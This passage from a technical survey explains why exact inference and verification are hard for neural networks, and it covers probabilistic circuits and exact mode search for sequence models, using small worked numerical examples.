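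Caching is also less effective. The units of a dense layer share a factor, so they form a single chain in the pseudo tree, without branches. If the search runs from the inputs to the output, the context of the next layer is the vector of all the dense layer's outputs. A stored answer can be reused only when a different input produces exactly the same vector. If the layer has 100 binary neurons and its output vectors are uniformly distributed, a search that reaches a billion vectors has less than a one in a trillion chance of seeing any of them twice.

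Real activation vectors are not evenly spread. ReLU neurons in particular output zero on whole regions of the input space. In the two-input network, both hidden neurons output zero wherever x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2. This region is a quarter of the unit square, and one stored answer covers all of it. In a wide layer, two inputs match only if every active neuron has the same value for both, which is harder to satisfy when more neurons are active.

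### One neuron added to a tree

The seven-variable tree from the previous section shows how little it takes to lose the savings. In that tree, A has children B and C, which have two children each. Now add a neuron that outputs 1 if at least four of the seven variables are 1, and suppose we observe that it did. The observation adds a factor over all seven variables. The treewidth rises from 1 to 6, all seven variables must lie on one path of the pseudo tree, and the context of each variable is everything above it. Without pruning, the three kinds of search examine this many value assignments:

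| Search | Tree alone | Tree with the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 254 | 254 |
| AND/OR tree | 42 | 254 |
| AND/OR with caching | 26 | 254 |

The observation also changes the most probable explanation from all seven variables at 0, which is now impossible, to all seven at 1. The new explanation has probability 0.4 × 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.105 before we divide by the probability of the observation.

For this neuron, a program can recover much of the saving by counting. For each value of A, it solves the part below A on B's side once for every possible number of ones among B, D and E, from zero to three. It does the same on C's side, then combines the two lists and keeps the best pair with enough ones. This works because three variables give only four different counts. With arbitrary weights, three variables could give eight different sums, and n variables could give 2ⁿ. This fits Barceló and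 colleagues' result that counting positive inputs is #P-complete even for a single neuron. Adding neurons over the same variables causes a different problem. With w neurons, the program must keep a separate answer for every combination of w counts.

### Narrow layers in binarized networks

Counting still takes little computation if w is small, which suggests that networks with narrow layers could be tractable, and binarized ones are. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, describe each neuron of a binarized network as a test of whether at least R of its inputs are true, after negating those with weight −1. On the four corners of the square, the two-input network has this form. The first hidden neuron tests whether x1 + x2 ≥ 2, and the second tests whether x1 + (1 − x2) ≥ 2. The prediction is positive if at least one outputs 1.

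A program can read the inputs one at a time and keep the two counts together, along with the total probability of reaching each pair:

| Step | Pairs and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| Counts after reading x1 | (0, 0): 0.70; (1, 1): 0.30 |
| Counts after reading x2 | (0, 1): 0.28; (1, 0): 0.42; (1, 2): 0.12; (2, 1): 0.18 |
| Outputs of the hidden neurons | (0, 0): 0.70; (0, 1): 0.12; (1, 0): 0.18 |
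| Prediction | negative: 0.70; positive: 0.30 |

The result, 0.30, matches the one in the first section. Storing the largest probability for each pair instead of the total gives 0.18, the probability of the MPE for a positive prediction. Storing the number of inputs gives the count, 2.

The same method applies to a network with n inputs and w neurons per layer, where all inputs and weights are −1 or 1. Each partial sum lies between −n and n, so it has at most 2n + 1 values, and the w partial sums together have at most (2n + 1)^w combinations. After the last input, the program applies each neuron's threshold, which leaves at most 2^w activation vectors because each neuron has two possible outputs. For later layers, the program computes the next layer's outputs directly from each vector, without partial sums, and merges equal results. It therefore never holds more than 2^w vectors, however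 deep the network is.

For any fixed w, the running time is linear in the number of layers and polynomial in n, but the polynomial's exponent is w, so the method only suits very narrow layers. With 100 inputs, the bound is about 8 million combinations for three neurons and about 10²³ for ten. At 14 neurons it exceeds 2¹⁰⁰, the number of different inputs, so it is no better than the bound for listing them all.

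A low threshold R also helps, because a counter can stop once it reaches R. This leaves at most (R + 1)^w combinations, regardless of n. But a neuron with 100 inputs and no bias has an R of about 50, so the training method usually has to produce low thresholds. Marzouk and colleagues find that width and R have a similar effect on how hard it is to compute Shapley values, which measure each feature's contribution. They also find that limiting the number of layers does not make this computation tractable.

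### Why narrow ReLU networks stay hard

The method for binarized networks depends on a narrow layer having few possible activation vectors. A layer of ReLU neurons can have infinitely many, because each output is a real number. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks with four neurons per layer, even with a single input between 0 and 1. Such a network can store a value for every variable of a logical formula in the digits of one number.

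The problem is easy when each layer has only one neuron. Each layer then applies an increasing or decreasing function to a single number, so the whole network also computes an increasing or decreasing function. This function has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces, where L is the number of hidden layers. Its zeros in the input range form an interval, which a program can find in polynomial time.

The hardness proof encodes an assignment to the variables y1, …, yn as a number in base 4, with digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, if y1 is true and y2 is false, the input is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Binary digits would not work because a ReLU network computes a continuous function, while the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2. In base 4, numbers that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1, so the network's digit-reading function can rise continuously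 from 1 to 3 in the gap. The function is 1 up to x = 1/2, rises as 8x − 3 until x = 3/4, and is 3 from there on.

To reach the next digit, the network multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the digit it just read. From 7/16 it reads 1 and computes 4 × 7/16 − 1 = 3/4, from which it reads 3. It also puts each digit back at the end of the number, so one full pass restores the original input for the next clause of the formula. A second number records which clauses have failed. At the start of each clause, the network shifts this number one digit to the right and writes a 3 in front. It removes the 3 if it finds a variable that satisfies the clause. The final output is zero if and only if the assignment satisfies every clause.

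For the formula (y1 or not y2) and (not y1 or y2), the input 7/16 satisfies the first clause but not the second, and the output is 3/4. Setting both variables to true gives the input 5/16 and the output 0. Three neurons per layer are enough for this computation, and the number of layers grows in proportion to the number of variables times the number of clauses.

So far, the proof covers only inputs that encode an assignment. A verifier must consider every real number between 0 and 1, and one that encodes nothing might also give zero. To exclude such cases, Bournez and colleagues start from the function

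F(x) = 4x − 1 if 1/4 ≤ x < 1/2, 4x − 3 if 3/4 ≤ x ≤ 1, and 1 otherwise.

Each application removes a valid first digit. An invalid digit gives the value 1, and F(1) = 1, so all later values are also 1. After n applications, the result is zero at exactly the 2ⁿ encoded assignments. F has jumps, so the network uses a continuous version that replaces each jump with a steep slope of width ε. This version creates a few false zeros close to shorter encodings, and another part of the network turns these inputs into valid assignments or something very close to them. A fourth neuron in each layer carries the result of this check to the end, where the network adds it to the output. The output is zero for some input if the formula has a solution, and at least 1/2 for every input otherwise.

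The results for ReLU networks with one input leave three cases open. The table also shows binarized networks with any number of inputs:

| Neurons per layer | ReLU, encoded inputs only | ReLU, all inputs from 0 to 1 | Binarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| 2 | open | open | polynomial |
| 3 | NP-complete | open | polynomial |
| 4 or more, but fixed | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial |

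Bournez and colleagues conjecture that two neurons per layer are enough for NP-hardness. They prove that counting the encoded inputs with output zero is #P-complete with three neurons per layer, but the corresponding question for all inputs from 0 to 1 remains open.

The construction needs far more precision than ordinary arithmetic offers. For a formula with ten variables and ten clauses, ε is about 10⁻²⁰⁰, while a 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, enough for 26 digits in base 4. So the theorem doesn't show that narrow networks used in practice are hard to verify. Unless P = NP, it still rules out a fast exact method for real-valued networks that relies on narrow layers alone.

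### Few inputs, few connections and random noise

Queries can be hard even without extreme precision if the network can have many inputs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a construction with one input for each variable of a formula. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the output is the number of satisfied clauses. Rounding any other input to 0s and 1s never lowers the output, so finding the largest output means finding an assignment that satisfies the most clauses.

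Many controllers have few inputs, so it would help if the difficulty came only from the number of inputs. With d inputs and one hidden layer of n ReLU neurons, each neuron changes phase along a flat boundary, and these boundaries cut the input space into at most on the order of nᵈ regions. In the two-input network, the lines x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 = x2 cut the unit square into four triangles. The function is linear on each region, so an algorithm can solve a linear program for each one. For 50 neurons and five inputs there are at most about 2.4 million regions, which is feasible. A second hidden layer of the same size can cut each of these into up to about 2.4 million more, for a total of up to 5.6 trillion.

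*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that there is almost certainly no better algorithm with a running time such as 2ᵈ · n³, in which the number of inputs d affects only the first factor. The proof translates the problem of finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph into the question of whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output. The number of inputs to this network grows only in proportion to k, so a much faster verifier for networks with few inputs would also give a much faster search for such groups of nodes. That would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that solving logical formulas takes exponential time in the number of variables.

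For a fixed number of layers, the exponent of n must therefore grow in proportion to d, and going through the regions is essentially optimal in the worst case. For fixed d, the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of layers, and the problem is NP-hard even with one input. Froese and colleagues do not rule out methods that skip most regions on particular networks.

Other queries can be easier, such as whether a layer is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) gives an algorithm that decides this for a single ReLU layer with input dimension d in time (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial. The algorithm searches for a region where the layer loses information and considers at most d + 1 neurons at each step.

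Limiting each neuron to a few connections doesn't help by itself either. The same paper proves that checking injectivity is coNP-complete even if each neuron has at most two nonzero weights. This is because treewidth depends on how the connections are arranged across the whole network. For example, each node of a square grid has at most four neighbours, but the grid's treewidth grows with its side length.

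Adding a little random noise to carefully tuned weights is unlikely to make every hard network easy to verify, although noise does remove the worst cases for some algorithms. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer and at most three inputs per neuron. An adversary first chooses weights and biases between −1 and 1, and each then receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. Soltanalian proves that no sound and complete verifier can run in expected polynomial time on every such network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently.

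The proof uses four neurons for each of the m clauses in a formula. Before the noise is added, the largest output is exactly one third of the largest number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy. Soltanalian starts from formulas in which either all clauses can be satisfied at once or at most nine tenths of them can, because telling these two cases apart is already NP-hard. The largest output is then m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60 ≈ 0.017m on each side. The combined noise in all the parameters moves the output by at most about 0.009m on average. The margin also grows with m, so it still exceeds the noise in large formulas, where a fixed margin would eventually be too small. The probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8).

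This argument covers one small noise level and base networks chosen by an adversary. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. Wurm considers a different kind of uncertainty, in which each weight can take any value in an interval and the verifier must decide whether some choice of weights causes a violation. Unknown weights multiply unknown activations, so linear programming no longer applies, and the problem is NP-hard even if every neuron just outputs its weighted sum.

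### What fixing a phase achieves

ReLU networks do have a form of context-specific independence, meaning independence that holds only when some variable has a particular value. When a neuron is inactive, its outgoing weights have no effect, so the neurons in the next layer no longer depend on it. If every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear.

How much this helps depends on why the phase is fixed. Sometimes a neuron has the same phase throughout the input region. For example, if x1 is at most 0.3 and x2 is at least 0.5, the second hidden neuron of the two-input network is always inactive because x1 − x2 is negative. A program can delete it without changing the network's output in that region. A neuron that is always active becomes a linear function, which the program can substitute into the next layer.

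In other cases, the search assumes a phase so that it can examine one case at a time. This simplifies the neuron's output but restricts the inputs. For example, assuming that the second hidden neuron is inactive removes its output and adds the condition x1 ≤ x2. In a dense first layer, each such condition involves every input, whichever phase the search assumes.

Ignoring these conditions can give a wrong answer. Suppose x2 is at most 0.6, the first hidden neuron is active and the second is inactive. The output is then x1 + x2 − 1. Choosing each input separately to maximize this sum gives an output of 0.6 at (1, 0.6), but this point violates x1 ≤ x2, so the second neuron would be active there. With the condition included, the largest output in this case is 0.2, at (0.6, 0.6).

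A linear program can easily handle these conditions once all the phases are fixed. While many phases are still open, AND/OR search would need to divide the remaining neurons into groups that it can solve separately. This is difficult because the conditions link the groups through their shared inputs, so fixing phases in one group can change which phases are possible in another.

### Neural networks as infinite trees

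We can also read a neural network as a graphical model with treewidth 1. Li, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models*, start with networks that use the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose values lie between 0 and 1. Treating each neuron as a yes-or-no variable, and its output as the probability of "yes", turns the network into a Bayesian network, but the ordinary forward computation doesn't give the correct probabilities for that Bayesian network.

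Suppose a hidden neuron is 1 with probability 0.5, and the output neuron reads it with weight 4. In the Bayesian network, the probability that the output neuron is 1 is 0.5 × σ(4) + 0.5 × σ(0) ≈ 0.74. The forward computation passes on the average value 0.5 and gets σ(4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.88. Li and colleagues construct a different model that replaces the hidden neuron with L independent copies and divides the weight by L. With two copies, the probability is about 0.81, and as L grows it approaches the forward computation's 0.88.

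The construction also gives each neuron a separate copy for every neuron it feeds into, and duplicates everything that leads into the copy. This removes all cycles, leaving a tree. Exact inference on a tree takes time proportional to its size, but this tree is very large because each step back towards the inputs multiplies the number of copies by L. With L = 100 and four hidden layers, a first-layer neuron has at least 100 million copies. The tree matches the neural network exactly only in the limit of infinitely many copies.

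The tree makes only the forward computation easy, and that was already fast. Li and colleagues don't intend anyone to build the tree and say that sampling from it by a standard method would be impractical. They value it for giving a network a precise probabilistic meaning, and they use it to derive an approximate method that works on the original network. The tree doesn't make exact queries faster, because removing the shared neurons reduces the treewidth but requires many copies.

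### Worst cases and trained networks

The hardness proofs construct networks that encode logical formulas or graph problems. Training does not aim to produce such networks, and the theorems don't show how often it does. The complete verifier in the test by Ladner and colleagues settled most of its queries within the time limit, but the networks had been trained to be easy to certify. Low treewidth is unlikely to explain this result, since even a convolutional layer contains a large grid. A more plausible explanation is that the input regions were small, which left many neurons with only one possible phase.

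Trained networks could still contain separate modules that a solver might exploit. Measuring whether groups of neurons are more strongly connected internally than to each other would not be enough to find out, because the primal graph has an edge for every nonzero weight, however small, and ordinary training rarely makes a weight exactly zero. The theorems in this section do not depend on measurements of modularity in trained networks.

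Weak connections are still useful for bounds. If the weight of x2 in the second hidden neuron were −0.01 instead of −1, deleting that connection would change the output by at most 0.01 anywhere on the unit square. A program could then compute an upper bound for the simpler network and add 0.01. This proves that the original output stays below a threshold if the bound for the simpler network is more than 0.01 below it. In closer cases, the program has to restore the connection. In a deep network, later layers can amplify the small changes from many deleted connections, and the combined margin can become too large to prove anything.

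Pruning, or training a network to be sparse, can make weights exactly zero, but this helps elimination or AND/OR search only if the zeros fall in the right places. Removing half the connections at random between two dense layers of 100 units leaves each neuron with about 50 inputs, and the layers remain densely connected. Removing the same number to leave two separate blocks, each with 50 units from each layer, halves the treewidth of the bipartite graph from 100 to 50. This makes the tables far smaller, but a table over 50 binary variables still has about 10¹⁵ entries.

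## Probabilistic circuits, a model class built for exact queries

Ordinary training produces networks with little independence that elimination or search can use. An alternative is to choose a suitable structure first and then train its weights, as is done with probabilistic circuits. A probabilistic circuit is a graph of sums and products that represents a joint probability distribution, with restrictions that make chosen queries tractable.

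A probabilistic circuit represents a joint distribution over all its variables, so it can predict any of them from any of the others. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) contrasts this with a neural classifier, which predicts a label from a full set of features but has no meaningful way to predict some features from the others.

### Sums, products and inputs

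A circuit has three kinds of node:

- An input node holds a simple function of one variable, such as I(x1 = 1), which is 1 if x1 = 1 and 0 otherwise.
- A product node multiplies the values of its inputs.
- A sum node multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are non-negative and normally sum to 1.

The corners of the two-input network give a small example. There the prediction y is positive (y = 1) exactly when x1 = 1, so the joint distribution of x1, x2 and y is

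0.3 · I(x1 = 1) · I(y = 1) · B + 0.7 · I(x1 = 0) · I(y = 0) · B,

where B = 0.6 · I(x2 = 1) + 0.4 · I(x2 = 0). The root is a sum node over two product nodes, and both products share the sum node B. For x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and y = 1, the circuit gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, as in the first section.

A cached AND/OR search graph has the same form, with OR nodes as sums and AND nodes as products. Programs can also learn circuits directly from data, usually by adjusting the weights to maximize the probability of the training examples.

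Each product node treats its inputs as independent, but the circuit as a whole can still represent dependent variables. For example, suppose a sum node gives weight 0.5 to "both variables are 0" and 0.5 to "both variables are 1". The variables are independent within each case, but in the mixture each one determines the other.

### Which property allows which query

The scope of a node is the set of variables at or below it. Three properties determine which queries are easy:

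- A circuit is smooth if all the inputs of each sum node have the same scope.
- It is decomposable if the inputs of each product node have no variables in common.
- It is deterministic if, for every complete assignment, at most one input of each sum node is nonzero.

The example circuit has all three. To compute a marginal, a program sets every input node of the summed-out variables to 1 and evaluates the circuit once from the bottom up. For the probability of a positive prediction, it also sets I(y = 1) to 1 and I(y = 0) to 0, and the root evaluates to 0.3.

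In a smooth, decomposable circuit, setting a variable's input nodes to 1 sums out that variable, because the summation can be moved inside a sum node to each of its inputs, and at a product node it applies only to the one factor that contains the variable. Without decomposability, the result can be wrong. For example, in the product of I(x1 = 1) and 0.3 · I(x1 = 1) + 0.7 · I(x1 = 0), both factors depend on x1. The product sums to 0.3 over the two values of x1, but setting all the input nodes to 1 gives 1. Smoothness is less of a restriction, because a program can add the missing variables to a sum node's inputs in quadratic time.

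| Query | Properties needed | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Marginals and conditional probabilities | Smooth, decomposable | Add at every sum node |
| MPE | Smooth, decomposable, deterministic | Take the maximum at every sum node |
| Marginal MAP | Smooth, decomposable, deterministic with respect to the query variables | Take the maximum at sum nodes that contain query variables, and add at the others |

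Each method takes time linear in the size of the circuit.

### Two passes to find the MPE

The upward pass computes the probability of the MPE. It works like the one for marginals, except that each sum node takes its largest weighted input instead of the total. The downward pass then recovers the assignment. Starting at the root, it follows the input that each sum node selected and all the inputs of each product node. The input nodes it reaches give the value of each variable. Smoothness ensures that no variable is missing, and decomposability ensures that none gets two conflicting values.

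If the prediction is positive, the branch for x1 = 0 has value 0 and the branch for x1 = 1 has value 0.3 × max(0.6, 0.4) = 0.18. The downward pass reaches x1 = 1, y = 1 and x2 = 1, which is the MPE from the first section.

Determinism is necessary because a maximum keeps only the largest input, while several inputs can contribute to the probability of the same assignment. For example, a sum node might have one input for X = 1 with weight 0.4 and two inputs for X = 0 with weight 0.3 each. Replacing the sum with a maximum selects X = 1, with a value of 0.4, although X = 0 has probability 0.6. A program could merge the two identical inputs in this small circuit, but in a large one the inputs may be different subcircuits that overlap on only some assignments, and finding the overlaps is hard.

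Darwiche (2022) recounts in *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* that some early research on sum-product networks, which are smooth and decomposable circuits, also made this mistake by using the two-pass method without determinism. Later papers pointed out the error and proved that computing the MPE is hard for such circuits.

### Why marginal MAP stays hard

A deterministic circuit can lose the benefit of determinism when some variables are summed out. Suppose the three inputs in the last example also set a hidden variable H to 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The circuit is now deterministic, because H distinguishes the inputs, and the two passes correctly find the MPE, H = 1 and X = 1, with probability 0.4. But if we sum out H and look for the most probable value of X alone, the two inputs with X = 0 overlap again, and the correct answer is X = 0.

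Marginal MAP is NP-hard even on circuits that make both marginals and MPE easy. It becomes easy if fixing the query variables alone leaves at most one nonzero input at every sum node that contains a query variable. In the first section, observing that x1 ≥ x2 left three corners. A circuit whose root separates x1 = 0 from x1 = 1 has branches with values 0.28 and 0.30, so taking the maximum at the root gives the correct answer, x1 = 1. A different set of query variables may need a different circuit, and building it can take exponential time.

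### Pruning a circuit until the answer is exact

A program can force the required structure by splitting the circuit on query variables. Each split makes one copy of the circuit for each value of the variable and joins the copies under a new root. Splitting on every query variable always produces this structure, but each split can double the size of the circuit. Choi, Friedman and Van den Broeck (*Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations*, 2022) limit this growth by pruning the circuit before each split.

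They illustrate the pruning on a circuit with query variables X1 and X2 and one hidden variable. The root gives weight 0.6 to X1 = 1 and weight 0.4 to X1 = 0. Under X1 = 1, a sum over the hidden variable has two branches. One has weight 0.7 and sets X2 to 1 with probability 0.9. The other has weight 0.3 and always sets X2 to 0.

The solver first computes an upper bound by taking the maximum wherever the query variables distinguish the inputs and adding elsewhere. For X1 = 1, this gives 0.6 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3) = 0.558, which is too high because the two branches use different values of X2. The solver also needs a lower bound, for which it can use the probability of an actual assignment, such as 0.256 for X1 = 0, X2 = 1.

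Next it computes, for each edge, an upper bound on the probability of any assignment that uses the edge. For example, the edge that sets X2 to 0 inside the branch with weight 0.7 has a bound of 0.6 × (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.222. This is below 0.256, so no optimal assignment uses the edge and the solver can delete it. Such deletions leave the probability of the best assignment unchanged and can only lower the probabilities of other assignments.

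The two branches under X1 = 1 now have different values of X2, so the solver can replace their sum with a maximum. This gives 0.6 × max(0.63, 0.3) = 0.378, the exact probability of X1 = 1, X2 = 1. Deleting one more edge under X1 = 0 removes the overlap there too. No assignment with X1 = 0 can exceed 0.336, so the solver finishes without splitting. In general, the solver alternates between pruning and splitting until the upper and lower bounds meet, which takes at most one split per query variable. It doesn't require the initial circuit to be deterministic, so it can also find the MPE where the two-pass method fails.

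Choi and colleagues tested the solver on circuits learned from 20 standard datasets with 16 to 1,556 variables. They ran 200 queries with 30 per cent of the variables as query variables and 200 with 50 per cent, allowing an hour for each. The comparison was with MaxSPN, an exact solver based on search. The average times for some of the datasets were:

| Dataset | MaxSPN, 30% | Pruning, 30% | MaxSPN, 50% | Pruning, 50% |
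|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLTCS | 0.004 s | 0.54 s | 0.01 s | 0.63 s |
| MSWeb | 26 s | 0.96 s | 1,543 s | 1.3 s |
| Netflix | 345 s | 5.6 s | none solved | 47 s |
| WebKB | none solved | 102 s | none solved | 576 s |
| BBC | none solved | 767 s, 9 of 10 solved | none solved | 2,757 s, 3 of 10 solved |

The pruning solver answered 199 queries in the 30 per cent group and 187 in the 50 per cent group, against 124 and 105 for MaxSPN. Search was faster only on easy queries, where changing the circuit took longer than solving the problem. The pruning solver did best when it split on the variable expected to improve the upper bound most. Choosing variables by the number of pruned edges instead reduced the totals to 155 and 146.

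A more recent solver gives up some certainty in exchange for speed. Shorvon, Mallmann-Trenn and Watson (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Maximum A Posteriori Inference*, draw assignments to the query variables at random from the model and compute the exact probability of each. If the best one found has probability p, the program can stop after

(1 − ε) / p · ln(1/δ)

samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the answer is then at least 1 − ε times as probable as the true optimum. For p = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this takes about 415 samples.

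The answer is exact if all the assignments not yet seen have a total probability of at most p, the probability of the current best, because none of them can then beat it. In the mixture above, a single sample of X = 0 is enough, because it has probability 0.6 and only 0.4 remains. But if the best assignment has probability 2⁻⁵⁰, the formula requires about 5 × 10¹⁵ samples. The method therefore suits distributions that concentrate on a few assignments. It can also certify answers from other solvers, such as the neural networks in *Neural Network Approximators for Marginal MAP in Probabilistic Circuits* (2024).

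### The price in expressiveness

A circuit with enough nodes can approximate any distribution, but it may need exponentially many. According to Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, allowing a small error does not remove this problem in general. They measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They prove that, for any allowed distance below 1/4, it is NP-hard to build an approximation with tractable marginals. The result covers every kind of model with tractable marginals, not only circuits.

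The proof takes a logical formula, adds a new variable Y, and defines a uniform distribution over the assignments with Y = 1 that satisfy the formula, plus a single assignment with Y = 0. The probability that Y = 1 is 0 if the formula has no solution and at least 1/2 otherwise. An approximation within 1/4 would put this probability below 1/4 in the first case and above 1/4 in the second, so one easy marginal query would show whether the formula has a solution.

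Leland and Choi also show that requiring determinism can make a circuit exponentially larger. Their example is a distribution over n × n grids of bits. Call a row or column good if its sum is divisible by 3. A grid has nonzero probability if it has an odd number of good rows, an odd number of good columns, or both. A decomposable circuit of size proportional to n² can represent this distribution as a mixture of a part that checks rows and a part that checks columns. Some grids pass both checks, so the mixture is not deterministic. Any deterministic and decomposable circuit that approximates this distribution to within a distance of about 1/16 has size exponential in n. This result doesn't depend on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

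These are worst cases, and they don't show how well circuits fit real data. Peharz compares circuits with other generative models, which are models that learn a distribution over the data:

| Model | Probability of a complete input | Marginals |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive network | exact | hard |
| Normalizing flow | exact | hard |
| Variational autoencoder | lower bound, estimated | hard |
| Generative adversarial network | generally unavailable | hard |
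| Diffusion model | usually approximate | approximate |
| Smooth, decomposable circuit | exact | exact |

Circuits trail diffusion models in image generation but do better on tabular data. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that TabPC, a tree-structured circuit from the same year, matches or outperforms diffusion models on standard benchmarks for generating tables, using a fraction of the compute. Circuits have also become faster. Peharz's first large-scale implementation was about 50 times slower than a comparable neural network, while a later one that groups many nodes into a single operation runs at about the same speed as the network.

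### Circuits beside neural networks

A circuit can also do one part of a task while a neural network does the rest. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (Grivas, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) uses a circuit to speed up language models that write text one byte at a time, where a byte is roughly one letter. Predicting several bytes at once is faster, but many existing methods treat the bytes as independent. Suppose a user asks a model for a capital of South Africa, and "Cape Town" and "Pretoria" are equally likely answers. Their first eight bytes differ at every position, so independent predictions give equal probability to 2⁸ = 256 strings, including "Cretoria", and only two of these are correct. A sum node over two products can give each correct string a probability of 1/2.

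In their system, a neural network reads the preceding text and sets the circuit's weights, and the circuit then proposes up to 16 bytes. The original language model checks the proposal and rejects bytes that don't meet its criterion. When the language model always chooses the most probable next byte, the final text is identical to what it would have produced alone, so a poor circuit only slows generation. The method made EvaByte 5.15 times faster and a byte-level version of Llama 3.2 2.24 times faster. Both models ran 1.17 times faster than when the bytes were predicted independently.

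In *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026) use a circuit to suggest what a rejected applicant could change. The circuit represents typical cases with a favourable decision. They multiply the probability of each case by e^(−cost), where the cost depends on how many features change and by how much. Because the cost is a sum over features, they can apply this factor exactly by adjusting the circuit's input nodes and weights.

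For example, the two-input network classifies the input (0, 1) as negative. The positive corners are (1, 1), which is one change away and has conditional probability 0.6, and (1, 0), which is two changes away and has conditional probability 0.4. With a penalty of 1 per change, the new probabilities are about 0.80 for (1, 1) and 0.20 for (1, 0).

The circuit can also exclude changes to fixed features, such as a person's age, without approximation. But the decision comes from a separate classifier, so the method samples from the circuit and keeps only the samples that the classifier accepts. Every suggestion therefore works on that classifier, but if no sample passes, a suitable change may still exist.

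### Carrying an answer over to a network

Without such a check, an exact answer about a circuit applies only to the circuit. If a circuit has been proved to be within total variation distance ε of a neural network's distribution, every marginal probability differs by at most ε between the two models, and so does the probability of the MPE. The models may have different MPEs, but under the network's distribution, the circuit's MPE is at most 2ε less probable than the network's own MPE.

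With many variables, this guarantee is often too weak to be useful. If the most probable assignment has a probability of one in a million, a distance of 0.01 does almost nothing to narrow down which assignment it is. Conditional probabilities can also be completely wrong. Suppose the network gives an observation a probability of 0.01 and always pairs it with a positive outcome. An otherwise identical circuit that always pairs it with a negative outcome is only 0.01 away, but gives the opposite answer when conditioned on the observation. A useful bound for conditional queries must therefore be small compared with the probability of the observation.

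Training usually minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the total variation distance is at most the square root of half that divergence. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.01 this way requires a divergence of at most 0.0002. Programs can compute the divergence exactly for some pairs of circuits with matching structure, but ordinary neural networks lack that structure. Test samples can be used to estimate the divergence, but they can't guarantee that it is below a given value.

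Verification needs a different kind of bound, because a violation counts even if its probability is tiny. An upper bound on a simpler function g becomes an upper bound on the network f if the program adds at least their largest difference anywhere in the region, as with deleted weak connections. Checking selected inputs can miss this difference. For example, g = x1 matches the two-input network at all four corners of the square, but at (0.5, 0.5) g is 0.5 and the network's output is 0. This difference of 0.5 is the largest on the square, so the upper bound from g is 1.5, although the network's maximum is 1. Finding the largest difference is an output bound query on f − g, which includes the whole original network.

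## Finding the most probable output of a sequence model

An autoregressive network generates a sequence one token at a time, where a token is usually a word or part of a word. At each step it takes the input and the tokens generated so far, called the prefix, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A special end token ends the sequence. Many translation systems and large language models work this way.

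The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end token, so a program can compute it exactly. Finding the most probable output, also called the mode, is an MPE query in which the input is observed and the output is not. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, so a program can't list them all. But each added token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so the probability of a prefix is an upper bound on the probability of every output that starts with it, which makes branch and bound possible.

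### Depth-first search with a first guess

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used this bound to find the exact modes of translation networks. Their method has four steps:

1. Run beam search, which keeps only the n most probable candidates at each step, where n is the beam size. Its output is the first incumbent.
2. Starting from the empty prefix, compute the probabilities of all next tokens. Consider the end token first, and replace the incumbent if stopping here gives a more probable output.
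3. Add each of the other tokens in turn. If the longer prefix is less probable than the incumbent, discard it. Otherwise repeat step 2 from there.
4. When no prefixes remain, the incumbent is the mode.

Suppose the end token has probability 0.2 at the first step and ten other tokens have probability 0.08 each. The empty output has probability 0.2, and every other output has probability at most 0.08 because it starts with one of the ten tokens. The search therefore stops after one level and returns the empty output, although non-empty outputs have a total probability of 0.8.

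Usually the search has to go deeper, and then the first incumbent affects how many prefixes it must check. For example, suppose a network has only two words, A and B. At the first step, A has probability 0.5, B has 0.4 and the end token has 0.1. After A, each word has 0.35 and the end token has 0.3. After B, or after any two words, the end token has 0.9. Beam search with n = 1 (greedy search) starts with A and reaches AA, with probability 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.9 ≈ 0.16. The mode is B alone, with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If depth-first search starts with AA as the incumbent and tries A before B, it runs the network on five prefixes. Beam search with n = 2 finds B, and the exact search then needs only three prefixes: the empty prefix, A and B. It can't skip A, because a prefix with probability 0.5 could still lead to an output above 0.36.

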